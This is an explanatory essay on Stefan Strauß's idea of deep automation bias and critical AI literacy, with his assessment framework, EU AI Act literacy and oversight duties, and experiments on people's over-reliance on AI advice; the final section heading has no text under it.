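# Stefan Strauß on critical AI literacy and the misunderstanding of AI

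## Why does Strauß think AI leads people to trust machines too much?

Stefan Strauß is a researcher at the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) of the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna. Technology assessment studies the social effects of a technology to inform policy and public debate. For AI, Humm, Lingner and colleagues (2021) include both the early research behind a system and the finished product. Strauß mostly studies finished systems in use, when an employee or official must decide what to do with the output. He thinks people in that position trust machines too readily and that AI makes this worse. His remedy is critical AI literacy, the ability to understand the basics of how a system works and to judge whether it suits a given use, including whether to use it at all.

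Strauß makes the argument in four texts. The earliest, *From Big Data to Deep Learning* (2018), treats AI together with big data, which he had written about before he turned to AI. In April 2021 he published *Deep Automation Bias*, which sets out a model of why people over-trust AI. That December he tied the model to critical AI literacy in *Don't let me be misunderstood*, a six-page article in TATuP, a journal of technology assessment. The longest text is *CAIL* (2024), a German-language report on AI in knowledge work. It came out of a project that ran from January 2023 to June 2024, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Technology Competence for the Constructive Use of AI-Based Technology in Companies*, and the Vienna Chamber of Labour paid for it. Strauß's explanation of over-trust hardly changed between the third text and the fourth, although chatbots came into wide use in that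 time. The 2024 report adapts the diagram from *Deep Automation Bias* and retells that paper's main example.

### An old bias and a new kind of machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output of an automated system without checking it. Researchers had studied it in aviation and clinical decision support before Strauß wrote about it, and he adds everyday cases such as unfounded faith in a translation tool. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also include cases where people favour the system's suggestion despite having contradictory information in front of them.

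Older automation follows rules written by people. Strauß's simplest example is a traffic light, which does y whenever it is in state x. Large rule-based systems can be very complicated, but a patient expert can trace which rule produced which action. In machine learning, a training procedure takes the place of a handwritten rule for, say, recognising a cat. It adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the example pictures, and the program then applies those numbers to new pictures. Deep learning does this with many layers of simple computing units, where each layer turns the output of the one below into something slightly more abstract. The procedure also identifies which features of the raw data matter, a job that engineers used to do by hand. It is hard to tell from the resulting numbers why the program classified one picture as a cat and another as not a cat.

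In the 2018 paper, Strauß grants that most technology is a black box to the people who use it. Whether a system uses rules or learned numbers may make no difference to ordinary users, who need an expert either way. But experts can predict and verify what a rule-based system does, and they may be unable to do so with a learned one. Strauß cites Joel Dudley, a developer of deep-learning models for health care, who admitted that "we don't know how they work".

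Strauß uses his own term, deep automation bias, for the stronger form that automation bias takes when a system is complex, opaque and changeable. The "deep" alludes to deep learning. He attributes the problem both to people's tendency to trust machines blindly and to the machines having become harder to check.

### Two debates and a wicked problem

Strauß offers this idea as an alternative to two debates about the risks of AI, which he criticizes in *Don't let me be misunderstood*. One is about ethical principles, such as avoiding harm or respecting autonomy, which he considers important but too abstract to apply. The other is about technical fixes for social problems. He includes in it much of the research on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which looks for ways to remove bias from data and models, sometimes by building automatic correction into the system.

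Strauß objects to the technical repairs for several reasons. Their goals are unclear, because researchers define fairness in ways that partly contradict one another, and transparency also has conflicting meanings. To an interface designer it can mean hiding detail so that the screen is easy to follow, while most people would take it to mean that they can find out what is going on. How well a system works also depends on where people use it. He borrows the example of a health-care algorithm that allocates resources well in the hospital for which its developers built it but may give misleading results in a small rural clinic, which cleaning the hospital's data would not fix. He also warns that an organisation can use a technical fix to avoid responsibility, by treating a question about its own conduct as a question about software.

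Strauß's most distinctive objection is to automatic debiasing, in which a component of a biased system tries to correct the bias while the system runs. Somebody who notices an odd result then has to understand both the bias and the correction, and may be able to see neither. He fears a vicious circle in which the two reinforce each other and every attempt to make the system fairer makes it more opaque.

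This holds for correction that runs unattended during use. But in much debiasing, a developer rebalances the training data or drops a variable once, before release, then tests the model and records what changed. That need not make the system harder to inspect, and the record may make it easier. Strauß does not separate the two practices, so his objection applies to fewer cases than his wording suggests. The example of the rural clinic is the better argument, since even a careful developer cannot determine whether a system suits a place they never had in mind.

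Strauß explains why such repairs disappoint using the idea of a "wicked problem", which the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber developed for social policy. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, including that they have no definitive formulation, no point at which the work is finished, and no test that can show conclusively that a solution succeeded. Planners also cannot practise on a wicked problem, because every attempt changes the situation, and every wicked problem is a symptom of another one.

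Strauß calls an AI system wicked when it is in use, connected to people and institutions that its designers could describe only in part. He accepts that the system taken by itself has a specification, an architecture and clear boundaries, so that half of the ten properties do not apply to it, and he admits that the ten may matter little to developers. He sees the main difficulty as the gap between a fixed design and a changing world. That seems right, and it gives a planner good reason not to expect a single repair to last, but it does not yet explain why anybody would trust the machine too much.

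### The model

In the April 2021 paper, Strauß explains excessive trust in AI with two overlapping circles, one for the system's behaviour and one for its users' practice. Each circle contains three groups of factors.

The first factor on the system's side is the data and learning method, which largely determine how good and how consistent the outputs are. The second is usability, meaning how easily people can operate the system and read its results. The third is transparency, which for Strauß includes being able to check how an output came about and establish who is responsible for it. On the user's side, he lists resources and practical experience, chiefly the time and knowledge that checking requires, along with skills and awareness of the problem, meaning whether it occurs to the user that the output might be wrong.

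Each factor has a counterpart on the other side of the diagram. Usability belongs with skills, since an awkward interface takes more skill to use. Transparency belongs with awareness, since a clerk can check how a score came about only if there is a full record and the clerk thinks to open it.

Uncertainty lies where the circles overlap. Studies of automation bias, as Strauß summarises them, link over-reliance to a lack of experience, skill or confidence, a lack of ways to check the process, heavy workloads and time pressure. A user who is unsure whether an output is right may lack the knowledge, system access or time to check it, while accepting it takes no immediate effort. Systems that learn from data are harder to check, so by this reasoning users accept their outputs more often.

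Two dangers follow. The first is automation bias, a familiar problem in which users trust a system blindly and misread its output. The second, which Strauß regards as new with AI, is loss of control, in which users cannot correct the system or step in. Each makes the other worse, because people who trust a system do not look for its errors or see a reason to ask for a way to override it, and people who cannot override it gain little by looking for errors.

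The circle can spread from a single user to the whole workplace. Unreliable outputs lead to unreliable decisions, which create pressure to react, and staff adapt to the system because the older way of doing the job has gone. In *CAIL*, Strauß describes how employees in a firm could end up with two sets of working practices, one to meet the software's requirements and one to get the work done. He therefore calls deep automation bias a meta-risk, meaning one that leads to others, such as undetected error or discrimination.

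Strauß sums up his model by saying that the greater the mismatch between what the system does and how people use it, the higher the risk. He insists that the factors on the user's side are not human defects that a friendlier interface would fix. This is fair, but his diagram partly encourages that misreading by listing time to check an output among the user's attributes. In most workplaces, the employer decides how many cases a person must clear. Kahn and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the organisation as a separate level, alongside the user and the technical design. In 2024 Strauß moves closer to their approach, naming organisational causes of uncertainty and pointing out that AI creates extra checking and correction work, which firms seldom discuss. A firm that buys a system to save time but allows no time for checking creates the conditions for automation bias by itself.

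The model has limits as an explanation. It assigns no weights, so a manager cannot use it to judge whether an extra ten minutes per case would do more than a clearer display. It also doesn't measure uncertainty. Strauß uses "mismatch" broadly, to cover false input, a misread result, and a correct result that breaks the law where it is applied, and it is hard to think of a failure that would not qualify. This matters less when the model serves as a list of places to look for trouble, which is how he mainly uses it. The interviews behind *CAIL* add some support, since practitioners in several fields confirmed that people misjudge AI-generated results, but they do not show that opacity is the reason.

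### Two autopilots

Strauß's favourite illustration is an aircraft autopilot. An ordinary autopilot follows rules to hold the altitude, speed and other values that the pilot sets. It needs a plausible model of the aircraft and its surroundings, with data on the engines, terrain, position and weather, but not a model of the world's full complexity. In Strauß's 2024 version, this information mainly serves the pilot, who uses it to check whether the autopilot is working properly and to correct it if not. Pilots can still rely too much on such a system, but training and careful design reduce this risk.

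Strauß describes a worst case in which an autopilot runs on deep learning, constantly takes in raw sensor data and keeps re-optimising the route, while the pilot has no effective way to intervene. The pilot is always reacting to a decision that the machine has already replaced. The pilot's corrections conflict with the computer's new decisions, and each conflict makes another more likely. Even a full explanation of the machine's behaviour would be useless to a pilot who could not act on it.

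This vivid example shows well how loss of control can do harm even when nobody trusts the machine, since the pilot is fighting it. It is less convincing as an argument about learning systems in particular, because the imagined autopilot both learns and lacks a working override. With an override, the pilot could switch it off, however obscure its calculations. A rule-based autopilot without one would also put the pilot in serious trouble, even if the manual listed its every rule. Most of the danger in the example comes from the missing override, which was a design decision that somebody could have made differently.

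### Does opacity produce trust?

Strauß does not give enough support for his claim that opacity leads to trust. In 2018 he wrote that people who cannot understand how a machine works feel tempted to trust that it works well. But a lack of understanding can also make people distrustful, as when buyers walk away from a used car because they are not allowed to look under the bonnet. Later in the same paper, Strauß concluded that "obscure, erratically acting machines can hardly be trusted at all". The two statements are compatible if he means that people are tempted to trust such machines but should not.

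Part of the answer must be how well the machine appears to perform, since users learn to doubt one that makes frequent, visible errors. When its results look competent and its errors are rare or hard to spot, users could find those errors only by examining how it reached its results, which opacity prevents. Some of the evidence in the 2018 paper therefore doesn't help explain why people trust machines too much. Strauß reports that a face-recognition system at a football match in Wales produced 2,470 possible matches, of which 2,297 were false. That system performed so badly that a police officer who used it for an evening would have every reason to stop believing it.

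His better evidence is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. In its best-known role, it imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user complained about a sore leg, it asked why the user had mentioned the leg. People took it so seriously that Weizenbaum was shocked, and some psychologists considered using it in therapy. The tendency to assume that a computer behaves as a human does is now called the ELIZA effect, and Strauß names it as one source of blind trust. This trust did not require deep learning. ELIZA was a small program of written rules that any programmer could have checked in full, but its users trusted it because it seemed to understand them and they did not know how it worked.

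Strauß's account also fails to separate people who trust a system too much from people who doubt its results but accept them anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, which resembles complacency and suggests negligence, from a strong form, in which operators transfer trust to the system without good reason and defer to it. Neither quite describes an employee who doubts a result but signs it off because there are forty more to get through. Strauß's factors of workload and missing alternatives explain that employee's conduct very well, but they don't involve trust. A lesson on the limits of AI might help someone who believes too much, but it would do little for someone who has no time.

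In *CAIL* Strauß also writes that deep-learning algorithms can change how they work in ways nobody can trace, and that chatbots learn from exchanges with their users. Some systems have changed through use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which he discusses in 2018, picked up racist and sexist messages from the public and soon repeated them. But many deployed models do not change as people use them. The developer trains the model and fixes its numbers before releasing it. Conversations do not alter those numbers, though the company may keep them to train a later version.

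Such a model can still be hard to predict. Chatbots commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get different answers, and a provider can replace the model without the user noticing. Strauß is therefore right that these systems are unpredictable, but often wrong about why. The cause matters because a system that rewrites itself needs constant monitoring, whereas a firm can handle a provider's new version by repeating its tests after each update.

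A system that never changes can also go wrong. *Bias does not equal bias* cites an example from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who classified bias in computer systems in 1996: an expert system for treating AIDS patients that had no way to take in new medical discoveries. Its mismatch with medical knowledge would grow as medicine advanced. The case fits Strauß's general thesis about mismatch better than it fits his emphasis on machines that alter themselves.

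His ranking of learning methods is the weakest part of the technical argument. Strauß writes that supervised learning, which trains on examples with known answers, is typically less automated than unsupervised, reinforcement or deep learning, and that deep learning is the most automated. In 2024 he classes deep learning as a special form of unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without known answers. But "supervised" describes the kind of examples a model learns from, and "deep" describes the model's layered structure. A deep network trained on labelled X-ray images is both. He also confuses how automated the training is with how automated the decisions are. A deep network may only mark a scan for a doctor to check, while a simple rule with no learning in it can automatically stop somebody's benefit payment.

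Without the ranking and the idea of a self-altering machine, a more modest argument remains. People accept outputs that they cannot easily check, especially when they are short of time and the outputs look competent. This was also true of rule-based systems, but experts could trace a fault in those systems to a rule, whereas with learned systems they often have to infer it from tests. Individual users may therefore trust AI no more blindly than they trusted older software, but other people are less likely to catch an error. They are less likely still to catch it where an organisation has removed the means to override the system or the people who knew how to do the job without it.

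## What is critical AI literacy, and how would people use it?

Strauß's proposed remedy, critical AI literacy, combines a basic understanding of a system with a judgement about whether it suits its use. In *CAIL*, Strauß leaves the skills for building and adapting systems to computer scientists. A recruiter or a hospital manager needs enough understanding to use a system, judge its results and question them.

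Critical AI literacy has three main parts. The first is basic knowledge of what AI is useful for and what its limits are, and an awareness that something could be wrong. The second is interpretation, which includes judging how informative an output is about the case at hand and checking whether it is correct. The third is coping with results that are faulty, misleading or merely odd. The user decides whether such a result is good enough for the purpose, then uses, corrects or rejects it, and if necessary asks somebody to examine the system. Coping is very important to Strauß's argument because an employee who spots a bad result but cannot act on it is in much the same position as the pilot in his example who has no override.

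Strauß says critical AI literacy should strengthen people's agency, and he avoids relying on the word "autonomy". He thinks employees can hardly answer the question "Does AI restrict my autonomy?", since the answer depends partly on how free they feel. A loss of agency is easier to see, for instance when staff can no longer change a result. He is also wary of the phrase "human in the loop", because he does not want employees to become assistants to the software. The phrase usually means that a person keeps control of an automated process, but it can also describe a person the designers added to serve the system's needs.

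### Why "critical"?

Most definitions describe AI literacy as the ability to understand AI in order to use it effectively and responsibly. Strauß cites the influential 2020 definition by Duri Long and Brian Magerko. He objects that such definitions take the use of AI for granted and so leave little room to ask whether it is worth using. A course based on the usual definition might show a teacher how to get better feedback on essays from a chatbot. On Strauß's definition, the teacher would also learn to ask whether a chatbot should give that feedback.

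This is a little unfair to Long and Magerko, whose definition includes the ability to evaluate AI technologies critically. Still, somebody can evaluate a tool carefully without considering another way to do the job, so Strauß has a point about emphasis. But most employees do not make this choice. Their employer buys the software, and an employee who has learned to question whether the firm needs it may have nobody to ask. The distinctive part of his definition is therefore most useful to managers and to works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in Austrian and German firms.

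Ullrich and Messerschmidt (2024) use the term differently in *Critical AI Literacy for the Common Good*, where "critical" means being able to make distinctions about the thing under examination. They start from Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, and capitalise "Artificial Intelligence" because they regard it partly as a brand. They want the public to understand the principles behind AI, such as how a program produces a picture of a raven on a tree without anything like a painter's blank canvas. They propose general education about tools for knowledge, whereas Strauß wants to help people decide what to do with a particular system at work.

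### Three levels and four questions

Strauß offers a three-level framework for applying the idea, which he first outlined in *Don't let me be misunderstood* and adapted for firms in *CAIL*. The technical level covers the system's data and learning method: where the training data came from, how the system handles new data, and whether it also receives data from sensors or other programs. The operational level covers how the system behaves in a specific use. At the legal and ethical level, the firm considers whether using AI for this purpose is lawful, legitimate and necessary.

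He puts the operational level at the centre, with four questions:

- Is the system's behaviour explicable, so that the people who work with it can understand it?
- Is it valid, meaning that the system works correctly and reliably and uses accurate information?
- Is it plausible, so that a person can follow how a result came about and has no doubt that it could be reproduced?
- Is it acceptable for this task, including in legal and ethical terms?

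"Plausible" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech, where an answer is plausible if it sounds right. The definition, from *Deep Automation Bias*, overlaps with explicability. The fourth question connects the operational level with the legal and ethical one, because a system can produce flawless results and still break data protection law.

Strauß separates the levels so that staff need not debate ethics every time they assess software. He points out that human autonomy is not the first thing to consider with an image-recognition system. The levels also help staff trace faults. If the data are sound but the system is unreliable, the cause may be a connected program or an unsuitable learning method. If the results are correct but nobody can tell how the system produced them, the firm may need a better interface. When the answer to all four questions is yes, Strauß concludes only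 that there is no recognisable risk in that use, not that the system is free of errors. He advises firms to repeat the assessment for different uses.

*Deep Automation Bias* sets out a stricter procedure for the same questions. Ideally, more than one person reviews the system. Reviewers need to understand both the system and the setting in which people use it, but they need not be developers. They examine what goes into the system, what comes out and what happens as a result. They move to the next question only if no significant doubt remains about the last. Otherwise they pass the system to a review board, which examines its design, behaviour and effects as a whole. Strauß wants this board to include technical, organisational, legal and ethical experts, or developers, planners, decision-makers and practitioners. He also recommends frequent in-depth reviews when nobody has noticed anything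 wrong.

If reviewers are unsure about the fourth question, whether the system complies with the law and ethical standards, the organisation should also take it out of service until the review is finished. This rule is demanding because doubt is enough, without proof of a violation. Oddly, Strauß does not apply the same rule to validity. A hospital that suspects its software of miscalculating doses has at least as good a reason to switch it off as one that is unsure about a privacy rule. He could reply that a miscalculated dose is also unacceptable, but then reviewers should not have to reach the fourth question before they act.

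### The applicant and the bookshelf

Strauß's hiring example shows what the questions are for. He cites an investigation of software that scored job applicants on video and let the background affect its rating of their qualifications. Applicants in front of a bookshelf scored higher than others with the same abilities. He adds that such software can also disadvantage Black applicants and people whose background has little contrast.

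Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people apply for a job. Half sit in front of a bookshelf and half in front of a bare wall, and the two groups are equally qualified. In each group, five people score 75 points for their answers, five score 70, five 65 and five 60. The software then adds ten points for a bookshelf.

| Points for answers | Total with a bare wall | Total with a bookshelf |
|---|---|---|
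| 75 | 75 | 85 |
| 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 65 | 65 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 |

The firm interviews the ten applicants with the highest totals. Without the bonus, these would be the ten people who scored 75 points for their answers, five from each group. With the bonus, all ten come from the bookshelf group, so five of the people with 75 points lose their interviews to applicants who gave slightly worse answers.

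A recruiter who accepts this shortlist passes the bias on without adding any of their own. Even if they conduct the interviews fairly, that does not help the five people who were not interviewed. The recruiter is also unlikely to notice the bias, because every candidate on the shortlist is good and the average score for their answers has dropped only from 75 to 72.5.

Of the four questions, the one about plausibility would reveal the fault, if somebody tests it properly. The firm could ask a volunteer to record the same answers twice, once in front of each background. If the software gives the volunteer 70 points and then 80, qualifications cannot explain the difference. The test takes an afternoon and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Asking about explicability might reveal a problem sooner, since a recruiter who cannot say why one applicant scored 80 already has grounds for a review.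 Asking about validity helps less if the reviewers only check for formal correctness, because the software may be adding up its points exactly as its makers intended. Once the firm knows about the bonus, the fourth question applies, and under Strauß's rule the firm stops using the software while lawyers consider whether it discriminates.

The firm could make the software ignore the background, but Strauß calls this a one-off solution to a symptom of a larger problem, because other irrelevant criteria may remain. The volunteer's two recordings would now receive the same score even if the software still gave lower scores for poor lighting. The firm should make the repair anyway, but it would also have to test recordings with different lighting, cameras and sound before it could trust the ranking.

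### What firms should do

A recruiter cannot arrange such tests alone, and much of Strauß's advice in *CAIL* is for employers with little experience of AI. He tells them to expect considerably more work at first, from planning to daily use. Before buying anything, a firm should decide which tasks it wants to support, what it hopes to achieve and what it does not want the system to do. It should then check whether the expected benefits are realistic in its own working processes. In every case, a person must be able to intervene and must have the final say.

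The firm should also plan for the work that AI creates. Strauß lists preparing data, maintaining the system, finding and correcting errors, checking results and deciding whether to use them, and he calls time a very underestimated resource. If a firm counts ten minutes of checking as part of each case, employees don't have to find the time themselves, as his earlier diagram seemed to imply they must.

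Strauß recommends labelling AI applications and their results, so that colleagues who receive a result know it may need a closer look. Labelling also helps to keep use within agreed limits, since a firm that introduced a system for one task should not quietly extend it to others. He wants employers to involve staff and works councils in these decisions, and to commit to using the time saved for better work, not only to cut costs and jobs.

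This advice works best for a system that a firm deliberately chooses. *CAIL* also describes AI being gradually added to operating systems and office programs that firms already depend on. Nobody settles the purpose of that AI first, because the firm never decided to buy it. Strauß suggests considering open-source alternatives, which may suit a firm with its own IT department but would be a lot to ask of a small accountancy office.

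### What EU law requires

EU law now also addresses AI literacy. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has required both to address the AI literacy of their staff. Its original wording required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

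The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. They must consider these people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the system, and the people on whom they use it. Under the new text, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

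In practice, this leaves firms a lot of freedom. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its guidance *AI literacy* that firms need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It does recommend keeping records, since a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Strauß could object to this definition as he does to others, although a firm that takes the possible harm seriously may well decide not to deploy AI.

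Article 14 comes closer to his main concern because it mentions automation bias by name. It applies to high-risk systems, including many used in employment, and requires providers to design them for human oversight. According to myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard the output, decide not to use the system, or stop it. This gives the overseer of a hiring system much the same choices as those in Strauß's coping skills.

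The omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed its application. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment systems. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The software in the bookshelf example would therefore fall under Article 4 in December 2026, but not yet under Article 14.

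Making people aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act for concentrating on providers and neglecting how design and context cause the bias. They also examine how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. Their criticism fits Strauß's account. A provider can display a warning but cannot reduce a recruiter's workload, and neither Article 4 nor Article 14 requires the employer to do so.

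### Who has time to check?

Strauß's four questions take time and skill to answer, and some require access to the system. In his model, over-reliant users lack all three, so the employees who most need the framework are the least able to use it. Users who trust a system blindly also lack the doubt they would need for the first question to be useful.

A wrong answer that looks right is harder still to catch. A chatbot might summarise a contract for an employee and give the notice period as three months when it is actually two. The employee understands what the chatbot is for, three months is a normal notice period, and nothing about the summary seems unacceptable. The employee could catch the mistake only by asking whether the summary is valid and checking the clause in the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

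Strauß's answer is in the parts of his proposal that do not depend on one alert user. Regular reviews happen whether or not anyone is suspicious, the board supplies expertise that the user lacks, and the employer plans time for both. An invented example shows why regular reviews can work. If 2 per cent of a chatbot's summaries contain a serious mistake, a clerk who reads one contract in full will probably find nothing and may conclude that checking is pointless. A reviewer who compares 150 randomly chosen summaries with their contracts has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, assuming that the mistakes are independent and that the reviewer recognises them. At ten minutes each, this takes 25 hours. That is a lot of time, but the firm can plan for it, and it is far less than every clerk would need to read every contract.

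A review of this kind shows roughly how often the system makes mistakes. It does not correct the next summary, so the firm still has to decide which clauses a person must always read. The firm might also change the software so that employees cannot accept a result without thinking about it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* discusses two design tools that add friction for this purpose. The "reflection machine" prompts users to examine their reasons, and the other tool presents "defeaters", which are considerations that count against the system's suggestion. Such tools could help people who would never think to ask Strauß's questions, although they too slow the work down.

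Strauß's reply therefore works for an organisation willing to commit the staff and time. A hospital or a large employer can assemble a mixed board and set aside 25 hours for a review. A firm with five employees probably cannot, and *CAIL* offers it a simpler checklist without explaining who would provide the missing expertise. For such a firm, the most useful part of critical AI literacy may be the option Strauß added to the usual definitions, which is to leave AI out of tasks whose results nobody there has the time or knowledge to check.

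## Does knowing more about AI reduce over-reliance?

Strauß's case for critical AI literacy assumes that people who understand AI better will accept fewer of its mistakes. His own evidence comes from the project behind *CAIL*. Strauß reviewed research, surveys and press reports. Between June 2023 and March 2024, the project team interviewed 12 experts from fields including journalism, information technology, finance, medicine, education and employee representation. The team also discussed its interim results with works councillors and labour experts in two workshops.

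All 12 interviewees said that people in their field misjudge AI-generated results. Strauß thinks how careful people are depends on how they use AI. He contrasts specialist tools, which professionals use for a defined task, with AI that people use in passing. For example, a radiologist may have software that marks suspicious areas on a lung X-ray. The radiologist can compare the marks with the image, and everyone involved knows that a wrong diagnosis can kill. An office worker who asks a chatbot to summarise a report may have no agreed standard for the result, and checking a text takes longer than looking at a picture. The same is true of AI that comes with an update to standard software.

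Strauß links this difference to the rules and standards in each field, not to less capable staff. Medicine has approval procedures, legal rules and professional ethics that demand care, and journalism and research have comparable standards. Education had much less guidance. He cites a UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities, over 90 per cent of which had no guidelines on AI in 2023. Many firms also feel unprepared. In 2024, the most common reason Austrian firms gave for not using AI was a lack of in-house expertise, cited by 12 per cent of firms.

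### The employment service's chatbot

Strauß's main example of a mismatch is the Berufsinfomat, a careers chatbot that the Austrian employment service built on ChatGPT. Its faults became obvious soon after its release. It recommended different careers to women and men, repeating gender stereotypes, and some of its answers were wrong or misleading. The website also warned jobseekers not to enter personal data. The employment service promised improvements. Strauß argues that the developers could have avoided many of these problems, which he attributes to a lack of clear requirements for the product.

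This case is a good example of a mismatch but a weaker one of over-reliance, because the chatbot was faulty whether or not anybody believed it. Knowing more about AI would also have done little for an individual jobseeker. A woman using the chatbot sees the advice it gives to a woman, but not the advice it would have given a man with the same interests. Finding the bias requires two conversations that differ only in the user's gender, much like the two recordings in the bookshelf example. The employment service's AI literacy therefore mattered most, because it could have run that test before the release.

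The interviews with twelve experts also have limits. They can confirm that a problem exists, but they can't show how often people accept a wrong result. Strauß based his comparison of medicine and office work largely on each field's standards, and he did not observe how often doctors and clerks check results. Most importantly, the project did not test whether training people reduces their mistakes, which would require experiments.

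### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Experiments have shown that even experts follow faulty automation. In a 1992 study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and a checklist that led them towards the wrong action. Of the pilots with an automated checklist, 75 per cent followed it, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional one. Pilots know a great deal about engines, so a lack of such knowledge cannot explain the difference.

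People do the same with current language models. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. The researchers chose such a model deliberately, so that nobody could defend the participants' trust as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. People without AI answered 27 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 9 per cent for people with it. The AI also reduced the rate at which people admitted they did not know the answer from 44 to 3 per cent. Some participants who would have been right on their own gave a wrong answer after asking the AI.

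That experiment shows how far trust can go, but not how much harm AI does in ordinary use, where it is right far more often. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes trust AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses students' conversations with ChatGPT while they worked on quiz problems. Students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6 per cent of attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only about 4 per cent.

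The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong. If ChatGPT gave bad advice in 5 per cent of attempts, students who followed bad advice in 4 per cent would have accepted most of it. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to count how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. They also have to count how often people reject good advice, since a course that taught everyone to ignore AI would eliminate over-reliance without helping anybody use AI well.

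### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The most relevant trial for Strauß's claim about medicine is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

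Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average gap. If both groups did equally well on the other three patients, the second group scored about 62 per cent on the cases with flawed recommendations.

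Qazi and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists even in physicians with AI training. This is plausible, but the trial had no group that worked without AI. The first group received correct advice on every patient, which may have raised their scores above what they would have achieved alone. A physician in the second group who spotted wrong advice and ignored it would still have lacked that help. Part of the gap may therefore come from the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice.

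The trial also did not include untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course was useless or whether physicians without it would have done even worse. But its results make it hard to believe that 20 hours of training, on top of a medical degree, is enough to make wrong advice harmless.

Strauß could accept this result. In *CAIL*, he cites a 2020 study of AI for detecting skin cancer, which found that faulty results can also mislead medical experts. If medicine is still safer than office work, the rules around doctors may explain this more than their resistance to bad advice does. A hospital can require a second reading or refuse to buy an unapproved system, and both measures still work when the doctor is tired.

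### Reading about AI and practising with it

To find out whether training helps, researchers need to compare people who receive it with people who do not. Puppart and Aru made this comparison among final-year high school pupils in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). They randomly chose some pupils to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

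Pupils adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1 per cent of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Pupils who had read the text also ignored correct recommendations more often, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study.

An invented example shows why that is worse than no effect. Suppose a pupil receives ten correct and ten wrong recommendations, and accepts nine of the correct ones and five of the wrong ones. After reading about AI's limitations, the pupil still accepts five of the wrong ones but only seven of the correct ones. The pupil has become more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. A general warning can easily do this, because it gives people a reason to doubt every answer without helping them decide which ones to doubt.

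A French classroom study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. It tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15, who learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they also predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot, as did pupils who had not attended.

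The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem. Half of these prompts left out important information, but the pupils were not told this. The results below are for the 116 pupils who completed the study.

| | With workshop (76 pupils) | Without workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
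| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The trained pupils were more careful with the bad prompts, but their acceptance of the good ones did not reliably differ. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. The text in Puppart and Aru's experiment failed to produce this kind of selective doubt. Untrained pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own tended to get worse results, which illustrates the danger of doubt without skill.

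The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that practice works and reading does not. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The final score improved by only about one point out of 20, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted longer than two days.

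The workshop also covered only part of what Strauß means by critical AI literacy. Clerc and colleagues did not test whether pupils could verify facts using outside sources or decide not to use AI at all. Strauß adds this second ability to the usual definitions, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

### Can AI literacy make people overconfident?

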